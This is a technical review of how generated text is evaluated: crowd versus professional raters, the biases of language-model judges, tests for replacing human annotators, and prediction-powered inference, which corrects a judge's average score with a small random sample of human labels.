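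Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, tested this on translations from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual machine-translation competition. They took 1,418 segments of news text, each one or more sentences long, for English to German, and 2,000 for Chinese to English. They compared ten translations of every segment. People had written three of the ten for English to German and two for Chinese to English.

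Six professional translators per language pair read the translations in the context of the whole document, and three of the six rated each segment. Using a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), they marked up to five errors in each segment and gave each error a category and a severity, rather than grading the segment as a whole. A major error, which could mislead the reader, added 5 points to the segment's score, and a minor one added 1. Minor punctuation errors added only 0.1, while a segment too garbled to analyse scored 25. Lower scores were better, and a segment with one misleading mistranslation and one awkward phrase scored 6.

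Professionals with an error checklist differ from crowd workers both in who they are and in how they rate. To separate these two differences, Freitag and colleagues had crowd workers and six other professionals rate the same translations on a plain scale from 0 to 6. Based on the published rankings, the table shows how many pairs of translations each set of ratings put in the opposite order to the MQM scores.

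| Ratings | Raters | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official competition ratings | Researchers and translators (German), crowd workers (Chinese) | 16 of 45 | 18 of 36 |
| Scale from 0 to 6 | Crowd workers | 4 of 45 | 18 of 45 |
| Scale from 0 to 6 | Professionals | 1 of 45 | 0 of 45 |

On the Chinese translations, the crowd workers reversed 40% of the pairs, while professionals using the same scale reversed none. Voorhees found that changing assessors reversed about 3% of pairs of search engines. Chance explains some of the crowd's reversals, because the crowd gave one rating per segment while the professionals gave three, and seven of the ten crowd averages were within 0.08 points of each other.

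However, the two groups also disagreed on a larger question, whether the human translations were better than the machine ones. The professionals gave the two human translations 4.34 and 4.29 on the 0-to-6 scale and the best machine 4.03. The gap was wider with MQM, at 3.43 and 3.62 error points for the human translations and 5.03 for the best machine. The crowd rated one of the human translations below five of the machines. That translation came last in the official ratings, although those raters compared it with another translation instead of the Chinese original.

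The German results are weaker evidence against the crowd. Two of the crowd's four reversals involved a translation that linguists had paraphrased to be as far from the usual wording as they could make it. Both groups of professionals ranked it above every machine, but the crowd put two machines ahead of it. Freitag and colleagues think that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. The official German ratings reversed more pairs than the crowd did, even though they came from researchers and translators, so some expertise was evidently not enough. Those ratings were also sparse, with fewer than one for every two segments.

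MQM scores also depend on how strict the rater is. Average scores from the six professionals who rated the Chinese translations ranged from 3.50 to 6.27 error points, a wider gap than the one between the best human translation and the worst machine translation. The ranking was protected because each professional rated all ten versions of a document, so a strict rater marked all of them down. An absolute score for a single system would not have this protection. The best evidence for the MQM ranking is that a separate group of professionals, using a simpler method, produced almost the same order.

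Changing the human ratings also changed which metrics looked good. For German, the metrics' average system-level correlation with human scores was 0.54 using the official ratings and 0.88 using MQM. Almost all the metrics agreed with the professionals' ratings better than the official human ratings did, so a researcher who validated a metric against the official ratings could have rejected an accurate one. But when Freitag and colleagues added the human translations to the systems being ranked, the average Kendall's tau with MQM fell from 0.64 to 0.12 for German, because the metrics did not reflect the higher quality of the human translations.

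Labels of this quality are expensive. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a team needs 951 ratings per system for German and 3,720 for Chinese to rank the systems reliably (an expected tau of 0.9 with the ranking from all the data). According to the MQM guidelines, having three annotators rate a segment costs about a dollar, so ranking ten Chinese systems would cost around $12,000.

### Readers who could not recognise machine text

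Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, studied what untrained readers notice. They recruited 780 people on Mechanical Turk and gave each one five stories, local news articles or recipes, some written by people and some by OpenAI's GPT-2 or its much larger successor, GPT-3. Readers rated each passage as definitely human, possibly human, possibly machine-written or definitely machine-written, and explained their answers.

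Readers identified the source correctly 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9% with GPT-3. Guessing would give 50%. The GPT-3 figure comes from 1,950 judgements and has a margin of error of only about 2 points if we treat them as independent, so collecting more labels would not have shown that readers could identify the source. With GPT-3, readers agreed with each other about as often as chance would predict, according to a statistic similar to Cohen's kappa. They were still about as confident as with GPT-2, and chose "definitely" for about half of the passages.

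The readers' explanations suggest why they did so badly. Clark and colleagues sorted 150 of the responses about GPT-3 and human passages. Of the reasons given, 47% concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and style, and only 25% concerned what the text said. Readers cited spelling mistakes and formality as evidence both for a human author and for a machine. Many underestimated the models. One reader decided that a GPT-3 story about a pirate who wanted to be at home with his wife and son must be by a person, because a machine would not understand such a wish.

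Clark and colleagues then tried three short training exercises on another 1,170 people. Written advice on what to look for raised accuracy to 52%, and comparing paired human and machine passages raised it to 53%. Three practice passages with the answers explained worked best, raising it to 55%. That improvement was significant overall, but not for stories, news or recipes individually. The practice passages also changed what readers looked at, and half of the reasons they gave now concerned content.

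Recognising a machine's writing is a different task from judging its quality. A reader who cannot tell whether a person or a machine wrote a recipe may still know whether it would work. The readers' reasons matter more here than their accuracy, because people who attend mostly to grammar will miss factual errors in fluent text whatever question they are answering. The failure also depended on who the readers were. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired five people who often wrote with language models and had them read 300 articles, some by newer models. Their majority vote on whether a machine wrote each article was wrong once. The texts differed from those in Clark and colleagues' study, so the results are not directly comparable, but they show that some people can learn to see what most crowd workers miss.

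Readers often could not tell which kind of rater had produced a published result. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) surveyed 45 papers on generating stories, poems and similar texts, and found that the vast majority left out crucial details of their Mechanical Turk tasks.

### What the labels mean for the correction

The quality of the human labels limits how well they can correct a metric. On the 0-to-6 scale, the crowd rated the output of one Chinese-to-English system, THUNLP, 0.08 points above the second human translation, but professionals rated that translation 0.31 points above THUNLP's output. Combining a metric with crowd labels would remove the metric's bias relative to the crowd, but any preference that the crowd shared would remain in the estimate.

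The derivation also works when the cheap measurement comes from people. A team could treat crowd ratings as G, collect professional ratings as Y for a small random sample, and use that sample to correct the crowd ratings. The saving would again be ρ², with the correlation measured over single outputs. Freitag and colleagues found that the official competition ratings had a very low correlation with the professionals' error scores on single segments, so those ratings would have saved few professional labels.

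## Language models take over annotation work, 2023 to 2025

The metrics that Chaganty and colleagues tested in 2018 could only compare an output with a stored reference. A language model can follow written instructions, so a team can give the model its guidelines for human annotators and get back a label for each output. In 2023 researchers began to report that these labels agreed with human labels about as well as human annotators agreed with each other, at a small fraction of the price.

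### How a language-model judge works

A language-model judge is usually a general-purpose chatbot model with a fixed prompt. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes several such prompts. The prompt for comparing two answers contains instructions to be impartial, to consider qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. The user's question and the two answers follow. The model has to explain its assessment briefly and then print a machine-readable code showing whether the first answer is better, the second is better or they tie.

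In single scoring, the model sees only one answer and rates it from 1 to 10. Comparing pairs can reveal smaller differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, from 15 pairs for 6 chatbots to 435 for 30. Single scoring takes one call per answer, but Zheng and colleagues expected its scores to be less stable because they are likely to shift when the judge model changes.

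Either kind of prompt can include a reference answer, which helps most with questions that have a correct solution. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, OpenAI's model GPT-4 compared two answers to a maths problem about buying books. The correct total was $280, and the answers gave $115 and $295. GPT-4 declared $295 correct and wrote that 100, 90 and 90 add up to 295, although it solved the problem correctly when asked it separately. On ten maths questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. Telling it to solve the problem before grading reduced this to 6, and giving it a reference solution that it had produced in a separate call reduced it to 3.

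### Agreement with people in 2023, and since

Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, used 6,183 tweets and news articles, most of them about how social media companies moderate content. They gave ChatGPT and Mechanical Turk workers the instructions they had written for three trained political science students, whose labels served as ground truth. ChatGPT's accuracy was on average about 25 percentage points higher than the crowd workers'. Its labels cost less than 0.3 cents each, about a thirtieth of the crowd's price. In 2008, Snow and colleagues had paid crowd workers no more than 0.3 cents per label, though for shorter tasks.

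The 25-point lead was over crowd workers, and ChatGPT's own accuracy was often modest. When judging whether a text was relevant, a yes-or-no question, it was right 59% to 83% of the time across the four datasets. Gilardi and colleagues also measured accuracy only on texts that both students had labeled the same way, which left out many of the hardest cases. Two runs of ChatGPT at a low-randomness setting agreed 97% of the time, compared with 79% for two students, but consistency does not rule out bias, as Im's judge showed.

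Zheng and colleagues studied preferences between chatbot answers. For MT-Bench, they wrote 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and collected answers from six chatbots. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. Their second source, Chatbot Arena, was a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and voted for the better reply. It gathered about 30,000 votes in its first month, and the researchers sampled 3,000 of them.

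On the first-turn questions of MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with a randomly chosen person on 85% of pairs, while two people agreed on 81%. These figures leave out ties, which removes about a third of the comparisons. Including them, the rates were 66% and 63%. Random guessing among three options would give 33%, so 66% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.49.

A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other if it makes fewer random errors. Suppose that every pair has a consensus answer, and that each person gives it independently with probability q. Two people then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.81 if q is 0.89. A judge that gives the consensus answer with probability a agrees with one person with probability

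aq + (1 − a)(1 − q),

which equals 0.85 if a is 0.94. Even a judge that always gave the consensus answer would agree with an individual only 89% of the time.

The agreement rate also depends on which chatbots are being compared. It rose from about 70% for closely matched chatbots to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. The six in the study ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained as a chatbot. A team comparing two versions of one product would therefore probably see agreement closer to 70%.

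Judges have since improved much more on some tasks than on others. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges in spring 2026 and found that their agreement with people on MT-Bench, again without ties, ranged from 78.8% to 85.1%, so the best newer model did no better than GPT-4 had in 2023. Noise in the human votes probably explains much of this, since the simple model above implies a ceiling of 89%. Judges have obviously improved on questions with a correct answer. *JudgeBench* (2024) tests whether judges can pick the correct one of two answers. In the paper, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 57%, even when prompted to write its own answer first. In Norman and colleagues' runs, GPT-4o scored 66.7% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.4%.

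### Position, length and self-preference

Position bias is a judge's tendency to choose an answer because of its position in the prompt. To measure it, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice, then showed judges the two similar answers in both orders. An early version of Anthropic's Claude favoured whichever answer came first in 75% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 30%.

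Recent judges vary widely in position bias. Norman and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. This measure misses errors that cancel out, so a judge that decided every pair by position would score zero if it chose the first answer on half of them and the second on the rest.

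Counting the verdicts that flip when the order changes avoids this problem. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian, all cut to similar lengths. When the judges had to pick a winner, changing the order flipped between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. Judges mostly favoured the summary next to the article, so moving the article from the end of the prompt to the beginning reversed the bias for three of the four.

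Position bias also varies with the task. On a set of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) recorded 794 pairs for which Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in both orders, and one pair for which it chose whichever came first. On MT-Bench, the share of the same model's choices that went to the first answer was only 4.1 percentage points from half. A team therefore has to measure position bias with its own prompt and outputs.

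The usual remedy for position bias is to run every comparison in both orders and count a win only if the verdicts match, as *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) does with GPT-5.1 as the judge. Randomising the order takes half as many calls and gives neither system an advantage, but it makes the systems look more alike. Suppose people prefer system A on 70% of pairs, and the judge goes by position on a random 30% of pairs and agrees with people on the rest. A's measured win rate is then 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 64%. Zarei and colleagues reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65% by letting judges declare a tie and having them consider each criterion separately before deciding. They did not measure whether the judges also agreed with people more often.

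Length bias is harder to isolate because a longer answer may be better. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a list and added a reworded copy of the same list to each. GPT-3.5 and the early Claude preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. In Zarei and colleagues' study, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons. This fell to 57% after a program counted the words in each draft and sent it back to the summarising model until it was close to a target length. This method works for comparing summarisers, but it changes the outputs, so it cannot be used to measure the true score of a product whose answers vary in length.

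*Judging the Judges* (2026) makes the distinction more carefully by comparing answers with padded versions, where a good judge should not prefer the longer text, and with truncated versions, where it should. Three of the five judges tended to favour padding, but they also recognised most or all of the complete answers. The Claude model in the test slightly preferred the unpadded answers and picked the complete answer over the truncated one 96% of the time. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict on MT-Bench, at most about 0.01 for any of their 21 judges. Zarei and colleagues' summaries were much closer in quality, which may have given length more influence on the verdicts.

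People also prefer longer answers. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue systems, the preference for longer responses was 17.3% among language-model judges and 12.9% among human judges. Only the difference counts as judge bias, so removing the whole length effect from a model's scores would overcorrect.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and the early Claude about 25% higher, but they had too little data to call this a bias. A judge that cannot solve a problem often accepts a wrong answer, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore measures how much more often a judge prefers its own wrong answer than a wrong answer by a similarly capable model.

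Two recent studies seem to disagree about whether hiding the author's name reduces judges' bias toward their own output. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which covers medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than a panel of other models ranked it, even without names. Displaying the names made the bias about 8% smaller. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges score selections instead of generated text, and self-preference disappeared when the source was hidden. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. Both results make sense if judges favor text written in their own style and also respond to labels, since hiding names removes only the effect of the labels.

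The medical study also found that judges favoured answers from other models in their family about as much as their own answers, so a judge should come from a different developer than the model being judged. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposes using a panel of diverse models instead of one judge. As with crowd workers, a panel does not remove errors that its members share.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

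By 2025 many teams reported an agreement rate or a correlation for their judge but had no rule for deciding whether it was high enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed one in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their test checks whether the model represents a group of annotators about as well as a member of that group does.

At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 outputs. If the annotators are Ana, Ben and Cleo, the test first leaves out Ana. For each output, it computes the share of the remaining annotators who chose the same label as the model, and the share who chose the same label as Ana. (For numerical ratings, it uses distance instead.) In an example with 100 outputs, the model matches Ben and Cleo better than Ana does on 12, Ana matches them better on 15, and the two tie on the other 73. Ties count for both, so the model does at least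 as well as Ana on 85% of outputs, and Ana does at least as well as the model on 88%.

Because the model is cheaper, the test subtracts an allowance ε from the human figure. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose labels cost the most. The model beats Ana if 0.85 is significantly higher than 0.88 − ε. To test this, score each output 1 if Ana did better, −1 if the model did, and 0 for a tie. These scores have a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.52, so

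t = (0.03 − ε) / (0.52/√100).

With ε = 0.1, t is −1.3 and the p-value is about 0.09, so the model does not beat Ana at the usual 5% level. With ε = 0.2, t is −3.3 and the p-value is below 0.001, so the model does beat Ana. The same labels can thus justify replacing an expert (ε = 0.2) but not a crowd worker (ε = 0.1).

The test then repeats the calculation with Ben left out, and again with Cleo left out. The winning rate is the share of annotators whom the model beats after a correction for running several related tests. If it is at least 0.5, which here means two of the three, the replacement counts as justified.

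Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets: Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B. The last two could not process images. The table shows the results for prompts without examples.

| Dataset | What annotators did | Annotators | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAX | Name the relation between two words | 8 crowd workers | 2 of 6 |
| LGBTeen | Assess chatbots' emotional support for queer youth | 4 experts | 2 of 6 |
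| MT-Bench | Compare chatbot conversations | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
| Framing | Answer yes-or-no questions about climate articles | 4 skilled | 5 of 6 |
| CEBaB-A | Judge sentiment about aspects of a restaurant | 10 crowd workers | 5 of 6 |
| SummEval | Rate summaries on four qualities | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
| 10k Prompts | Rate the quality of prompts | 13 skilled | 2 of 6 |
| CEBaB-S | Give the star rating of a restaurant review | 10 crowd workers | 6 of 6 |
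| Lesion | Score features of skin lesions in images | 6 skilled | 2 of 4 |
| KiloGram | Describe abstract shapes in words | 50 crowd workers | 1 of 4 |

That makes 25 passes in 56 attempts. With other prompting methods, such as adding four labelled examples, at least one model passed on every dataset except MT-Bench. GPT-4 had earlier agreed with people on MT-Bench more often than people agreed with each other, but this test used only 120 of the benchmark's items, with about two labels each. Results also varied within datasets. On the skin lesions, all the models passed on questions about colour but had trouble with asymmetry and irregular borders.

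*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed the requirement that the same people label every item, which 11 of its 20 datasets did not meet. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's, and checks that disagreement among the three rises by no more than 10%. Eighteen models passed in 71 of 201 cases (35%), or 95 (47%) with each model's best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt, and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17. No model passed on the datasets about persuasion and loneliness. For one set of images that also had independent correct labels, 9 combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as a human annotator, and 8 of them passed, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

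A judge can pass either test and still give a wrong average. Suppose three experts label 100 outputs identically, and the judge matches them on 90 but wrongly fails the other 10. The judge does at least as well as each expert on 90% of outputs, and each expert does at least as well as the judge on all of them. With the expert allowance of 0.2, t is (0.10 − 0.20)/0.03 = −3.3 for each expert, so the judge wins against all three, even though the share of outputs it passes is ten points too low. Researchers have since proved more generally that a judge with high agreement can still have a large bias.

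### Agreement as grounds for replacing people

A single agreement figure can also hide large differences between the questions a judge answers. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts and several language models rate 200 conversations in which one person describes a problem and another offers support. The ratings covered 21 dimensions, such as whether the supporter gave practical advice or dismissed the other person's emotions. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises disagreements by the square of their size, so a four-point gap counts sixteen times as much as a one-point gap. Kappa between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts ranged from 0.17 to 0.86, depending on the dimension. Kim cites this range as a reason not to replace human reviewers on the basis of overall agreement.

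Kumar and colleagues came to a more favourable conclusion, because the experts' agreement with each other varied just as much, from 0.11 to 0.84. Experts agreed well on whether a reply gave practical advice (0.77), but poorly on whether it conveyed an understanding of the other person's feelings (0.29). The model mostly did badly where the experts did, and its median kappa of 0.60 was slightly above their 0.58. This comparison somewhat favours the model, because its ratings were compared with the median of the three experts' ratings, which is less noisy than the single ratings used to compare experts with each other. Still, a low kappa on a vague question may be due more to the question than to the judge. Kim's point holds for the overall figure, because a team can't infer from a median of 0.60 that the model is reliable on the dimension the team cares about.

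A judge can agree closely with people on a dimension and still be rating a different quality. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, apply the social-science distinction between a reliable measurement, which gives the same result when repeated, and a valid one, which reflects the concept it is supposed to measure. Researchers had mostly defended judges by showing that their scores correlate with human ratings, but this is good evidence only if the human ratings are valid and the judge and the people answered the same question.

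Judges and human annotators were often given different instructions. In SummEval, annotators rated fluency by considering whether individual sentences were grammatical and well written, and scored five summaries side by side from 1 to 5. Chehbouni and colleagues compared the prompts of three later studies that tested judges against these ratings. One used its own definition of fluency and a scale from 1 to 3, another kept the original definition but also tried a scale from 1 to 100, and the third gave no definition. The judges' scores could still correlate with the annotators' because summaries that are good in one way tend to be good in others. If human ratings of fluency and relevance correlate at 0.7, a judge whose fluency scores exactly match the human relevance ratings will also correlate at 0.7 with the human fluency ratings. The error would become obvious only when the judge gave low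 fluency scores to a system that writes polished sentences about the wrong subject.

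## Prediction-powered inference: correcting a judge with a small random sample, 2023 to 2026

A judge can agree with people on most outputs and still give the wrong average score. To estimate the true score, a team therefore has to measure the judge's bias and subtract it. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) does this with a small random sample of human labels. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) developed the method for scientists with a few trustworthy measurements and many machine predictions. To estimate how much of the Amazon rainforest has disappeared, for example, the researchers combined a few labels, collected largely through field visits, with predictions from satellite images. Evaluating a chatbot is the same kind of problem, with human labels as the measurements and the judge's verdicts as the predictions.

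### The estimator and its variance

Suppose people have labelled n randomly chosen outputs, the calibration sample. The judge has labelled those n outputs and also N others, the judge-only set. Write Y for the human label and F for the judge's verdict, each 1 for good and 0 for bad. Then

estimate = (average of F over the judge-only set) − (average of F − Y over the calibration sample).

The second term is the judge bias, measured on the outputs with both labels. In the running example, the judge passes 66% of the 10,000 outputs. On the 200 outputs in the calibration sample, it also passes 66%, while people pass 60%, so the judge bias is 6 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 66% − 6% = 60%.

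As with the control-variate estimator, the estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is, even if its verdicts are random. Both sets are random draws from the same outputs, so the two averages of F cancel in expectation.

For a simple average, the prediction-powered estimator is the estimator of Chaganty and colleagues with the weight λ fixed at 1. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the idea to medians, regression coefficients and many other quantities, with confidence intervals that require no assumptions about how the predictions were made.

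The calibration sample and the judge-only set are independent, so their variances add up:

variance = Var(F − Y)/n + Var(F)/N.

In the calibration sample, the judge wrongly passes 24 outputs, wrongly fails 12 and is right on the other 164. F − Y therefore averages 0.06, its square averages 36/200 = 0.18, and its variance is 0.18 − 0.06² = 0.1764. The variance of the judge's verdicts is 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.2244. Hence

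variance = 0.1764/200 + 0.2244/10,000 = 0.000904,

which gives a standard error of 3.0 points and an interval of 60% plus or minus 5.9 points. The 200 human labels alone gave plus or minus 6.8, so the gain is modest. Almost none of the precision of the 10,000 verdicts (plus or minus 0.9) survives the correction, because we know the judge bias only from 200 outputs. With a million verdicts the interval would still be plus or minus 5.8.

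Plain PPI can also do worse than the human labels alone. For the judge that tosses a coin, the variance of F − Y is 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49, about twice the variance of the labels, and the interval widens to plus or minus 9.8 points. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, when the judge-only set is large, plain PPI helps only if Var(F) is less than twice Cov(Y, F). For pass-or-fail verdicts, the share of good outputs must be more than 50 percentage points higher among those the judge passes than among those it fails. In the running example, the shares are 108/132 = 82% and 12/68 = 18%, so the judge meets this condition.

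In the original scientific applications, the models were good enough for PPI to reduce the number of labels needed. Angelopoulos and colleagues took six datasets with known answers, hid most of the labels and counted how many labels they needed to establish a given finding. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, PPI needed 189 labelled images, compared with 449 for labels alone. For a finding about gene expression in yeast, it needed 764 labels instead of 900. In all the applications, treating the predictions as measurements gave an interval that missed the true value.

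### The tuning weight

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, made the weight on the predictions adjustable. Their estimate of an average is

estimate = (average of Y) + λ × (average of F over the judge-only set − average of F over the calibration sample).

With λ = 0 only the human labels count, and λ = 1 is plain PPI. As in the control-variate method, some value of λ gives the lowest variance:

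λ* = Cov(Y, F) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(F)).

The factor 1 + n/N lowers the weight a little, because the average over the judge-only set has a sampling error of its own. In the running example, the human label and the verdict are both 1 on 54% of outputs, so the covariance is 0.54 − 0.60 × 0.66 = 0.144 and

λ* = 0.144 / (1.02 × 0.2244) = 0.63.

The best weight is below 1 because 82% of the outputs the judge passes are good, and so are 18% of those it fails. If the calibration sample happens to contain one more output that the judge passes and one fewer that it fails, the expected number of good outputs in the sample rises by 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. Plain PPI subtracts 1 to correct for this, which is too much, while the tuned form subtracts 0.63.

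Putting λ* into the variance gives

variance = Var(Y)/n × (1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)).

Here the squared correlation ρ² is 0.144²/(0.24 × 0.2244) = 0.385, so the bracket equals 0.623 and the interval is plus or minus 5.4 points. The effective sample size is 200/0.623 = 321, which means the 200 labels and the judge together give an estimate as precise as 321 human labels would alone.

| Method | Estimate | Margin of error | Effective sample size |
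|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 judge verdicts, uncorrected | 66% | ±0.9 points, but biased | – |
| 200 human labels | 60% | ±6.8 points | 200 |
| Plain PPI | 60% | ±5.9 points | 265 |
| Tuned PPI | 60% | ±5.4 points | 321 |

Since ρ² is never negative, the bracket never exceeds 1, so with the best weight the estimate is at least as precise as one from the human labels alone. If the judge's verdicts are uncorrelated with the human labels, the best weight is zero. A judge that always gave the opposite verdict to people would get a weight close to −1 and would be as useful as a perfect judge.

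Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic proved that when a team estimates λ* from the calibration sample, the variance approaches the value it would have with λ* itself as the number of labels grows. The tuned form is therefore asymptotically never worse than human labels alone.

### The cost of tuning with few labels

The abstract of the PPI++ paper promises intervals that "always improve on classical intervals", meaning those from the labels alone. The proof covers only large samples, while a team turns to PPI because it has few labels. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, therefore worked out the variance for a finite number of labels, mostly assuming an unlimited judge-only set. If labels and verdicts follow a normal distribution, tuned PPI beats the human labels alone only when the correlation between them, ignoring its sign, exceeds

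1/√(n − 2).

With 200 labels the threshold is 0.07, and with 20 it is 0.24. A judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the labels multiplies the variance by 1 + 1/(n − 1), an increase of 0.5% with 200 labels and 5% with 20. Pass-or-fail labels aren't normally distributed, so these figures are rules of thumb. They suggest that a team with 200 labels and a reasonably good judge risks very little by tuning.

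The reported interval is a bigger worry than the variance. The usual calculation picks the weight that minimizes the estimated error in the calibration sample, then reports that error as if the weight had been fixed beforehand. Mani and colleagues show that the resulting interval is narrower than the one from human labels alone even when the estimate is less precise. In their test on protein data, where predictions and labels had a correlation of 0.81, the tuned intervals with 20 labels contained the true value 87% of the time, less often than the intervals from labels alone.

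Their remedy is cross-fitting, which splits the labels into two halves, estimates λ on each half, applies it to the other half and averages the two results. The estimate is then exactly unbiased, and its intervals covered the true value about as often as the classical ones. But each λ comes from half as many labels, so the threshold for the correlation rises to 1/√(n/2 − 2), or 0.35 with 20 labels and 0.10 with 200.

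### The labelled outputs must be a random draw

PPI assumes nothing about the judge, but it does assume that the labelled outputs are a random draw from the outputs under evaluation. Staff who review transcripts may prefer to spend their time on the ones that look odd. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 outputs look odd and that the judge makes all of its net error on those:

| | Outputs | Judge passes | People would pass | Judge bias |
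|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-looking | 2,000 | 70% | 40% | +30 points |
| Ordinary | 8,000 | 65% | 65% | 0 |
| All | 10,000 | 66% | 60% | +6 points |

If people label 200 of the odd outputs, they measure a judge bias of 30 points, and plain PPI gives an estimate of 66% − 30% = 36%. The true score is 60%, so the uncorrected 66% was much closer. If the judge wrongly passes 42% of the odd outputs and wrongly fails 12%, the interval around the 36% is plus or minus 9.3 points. Labelling ten times as many odd outputs would narrow it to plus or minus 3.1 points, still centred on 36%.

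Tuning doesn't help either. With those error rates, the judge passes 70% of the good odd outputs and 70% of the bad ones, so its verdicts don't correlate with the labels and λ is zero. The estimate is then the average of the human labels, 40%. Human labels alone are just as vulnerable to selective labelling, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* also found with house-price data.

In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025) measured how badly the intervals fail when the labelled sample is not random. They estimated the accuracy of image classifiers, but made images more likely to be labelled if a classifier predicted that they showed one particular kind of object. Intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 90% of the time did so 50% of the time with 50 labels and 16% with 500, because the additional labels narrowed the intervals without removing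 the bias.

Weighting each labelled image to undo the selection brought coverage back to between 91% and 94%. In the example with odd outputs, a team could label 100 odd and 100 ordinary outputs and weight the judge's bias on each kind by that kind's share of all outputs. This gives an overall bias of 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 0 = 6 points and the correct estimate of 60%. The method works only if the team knows the shares and has labelled some outputs of each kind. Later methods choose outputs with unequal but known probabilities to get a more precise estimate from the same number of labels.

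A random sample of outputs labeled in spring may no longer represent the system's outputs in autumn. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) lists this drift among the method's limitations. The same problem arises when a team reuses one system's labels to correct the judge's score for another. The judge in the running example would give a score of 84% to a system whose true score is 90%. Subtracting the 6 points measured on the system with a true score of 60% would lower that to 78%, which is 12 points too low.

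The judge must also be independent of the calibration sample. If a team rewrites the judge's prompt until the verdicts match the 200 human labels, the judge will probably make fewer errors on those outputs than on the rest, and the correction will be too small. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* calls this double-dipping and shows that it makes the intervals too narrow. A team can avoid it by using separate labels to improve the prompt, or by dividing the labels into several parts and taking the verdicts on each part from a judge developed only on the others.

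### Correcting a ranking from pairwise preferences

Many evaluations ask people which of two answers is better, and the usual way to turn such votes into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each system a strength. If systems A and B have strengths a and b, then

P(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + e^(a − b)).

Equal strengths give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one unit gives 73%. Each vote has a loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that outcome. Fitting the model means finding the strengths with the lowest average loss.

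Boyeau and colleagues added the judge's votes by applying PPI to the loss:

total loss = (loss on the human votes) + λ × (loss on the judge's votes in the judge-only set − loss on the judge's votes in the calibration sample).

For any given strengths, the bracket averages zero over repeated random samples, so the total loss is right on average, as before.

With only two systems, the result is the tuned estimate in another form. Write d for b − a, and let a vote y be 1 if B wins and 0 if A wins. The loss on one vote is log(1 + e^d) − yd. When we combine the three averages, the logarithm appears 1 + λ − λ = 1 times, so the total loss is log(1 + e^d) − pd, where p is the tuned PPI estimate of B's win rate. Its slope is zero at

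d = log(p / (1 − p)).

If we treat the running example as votes, with B winning 60% according to people and 66% according to the judge, the corrected gap in strength is log(0.60/0.40) = 0.41. Using the judge's votes alone would give log(0.66/0.34) = 0.66.

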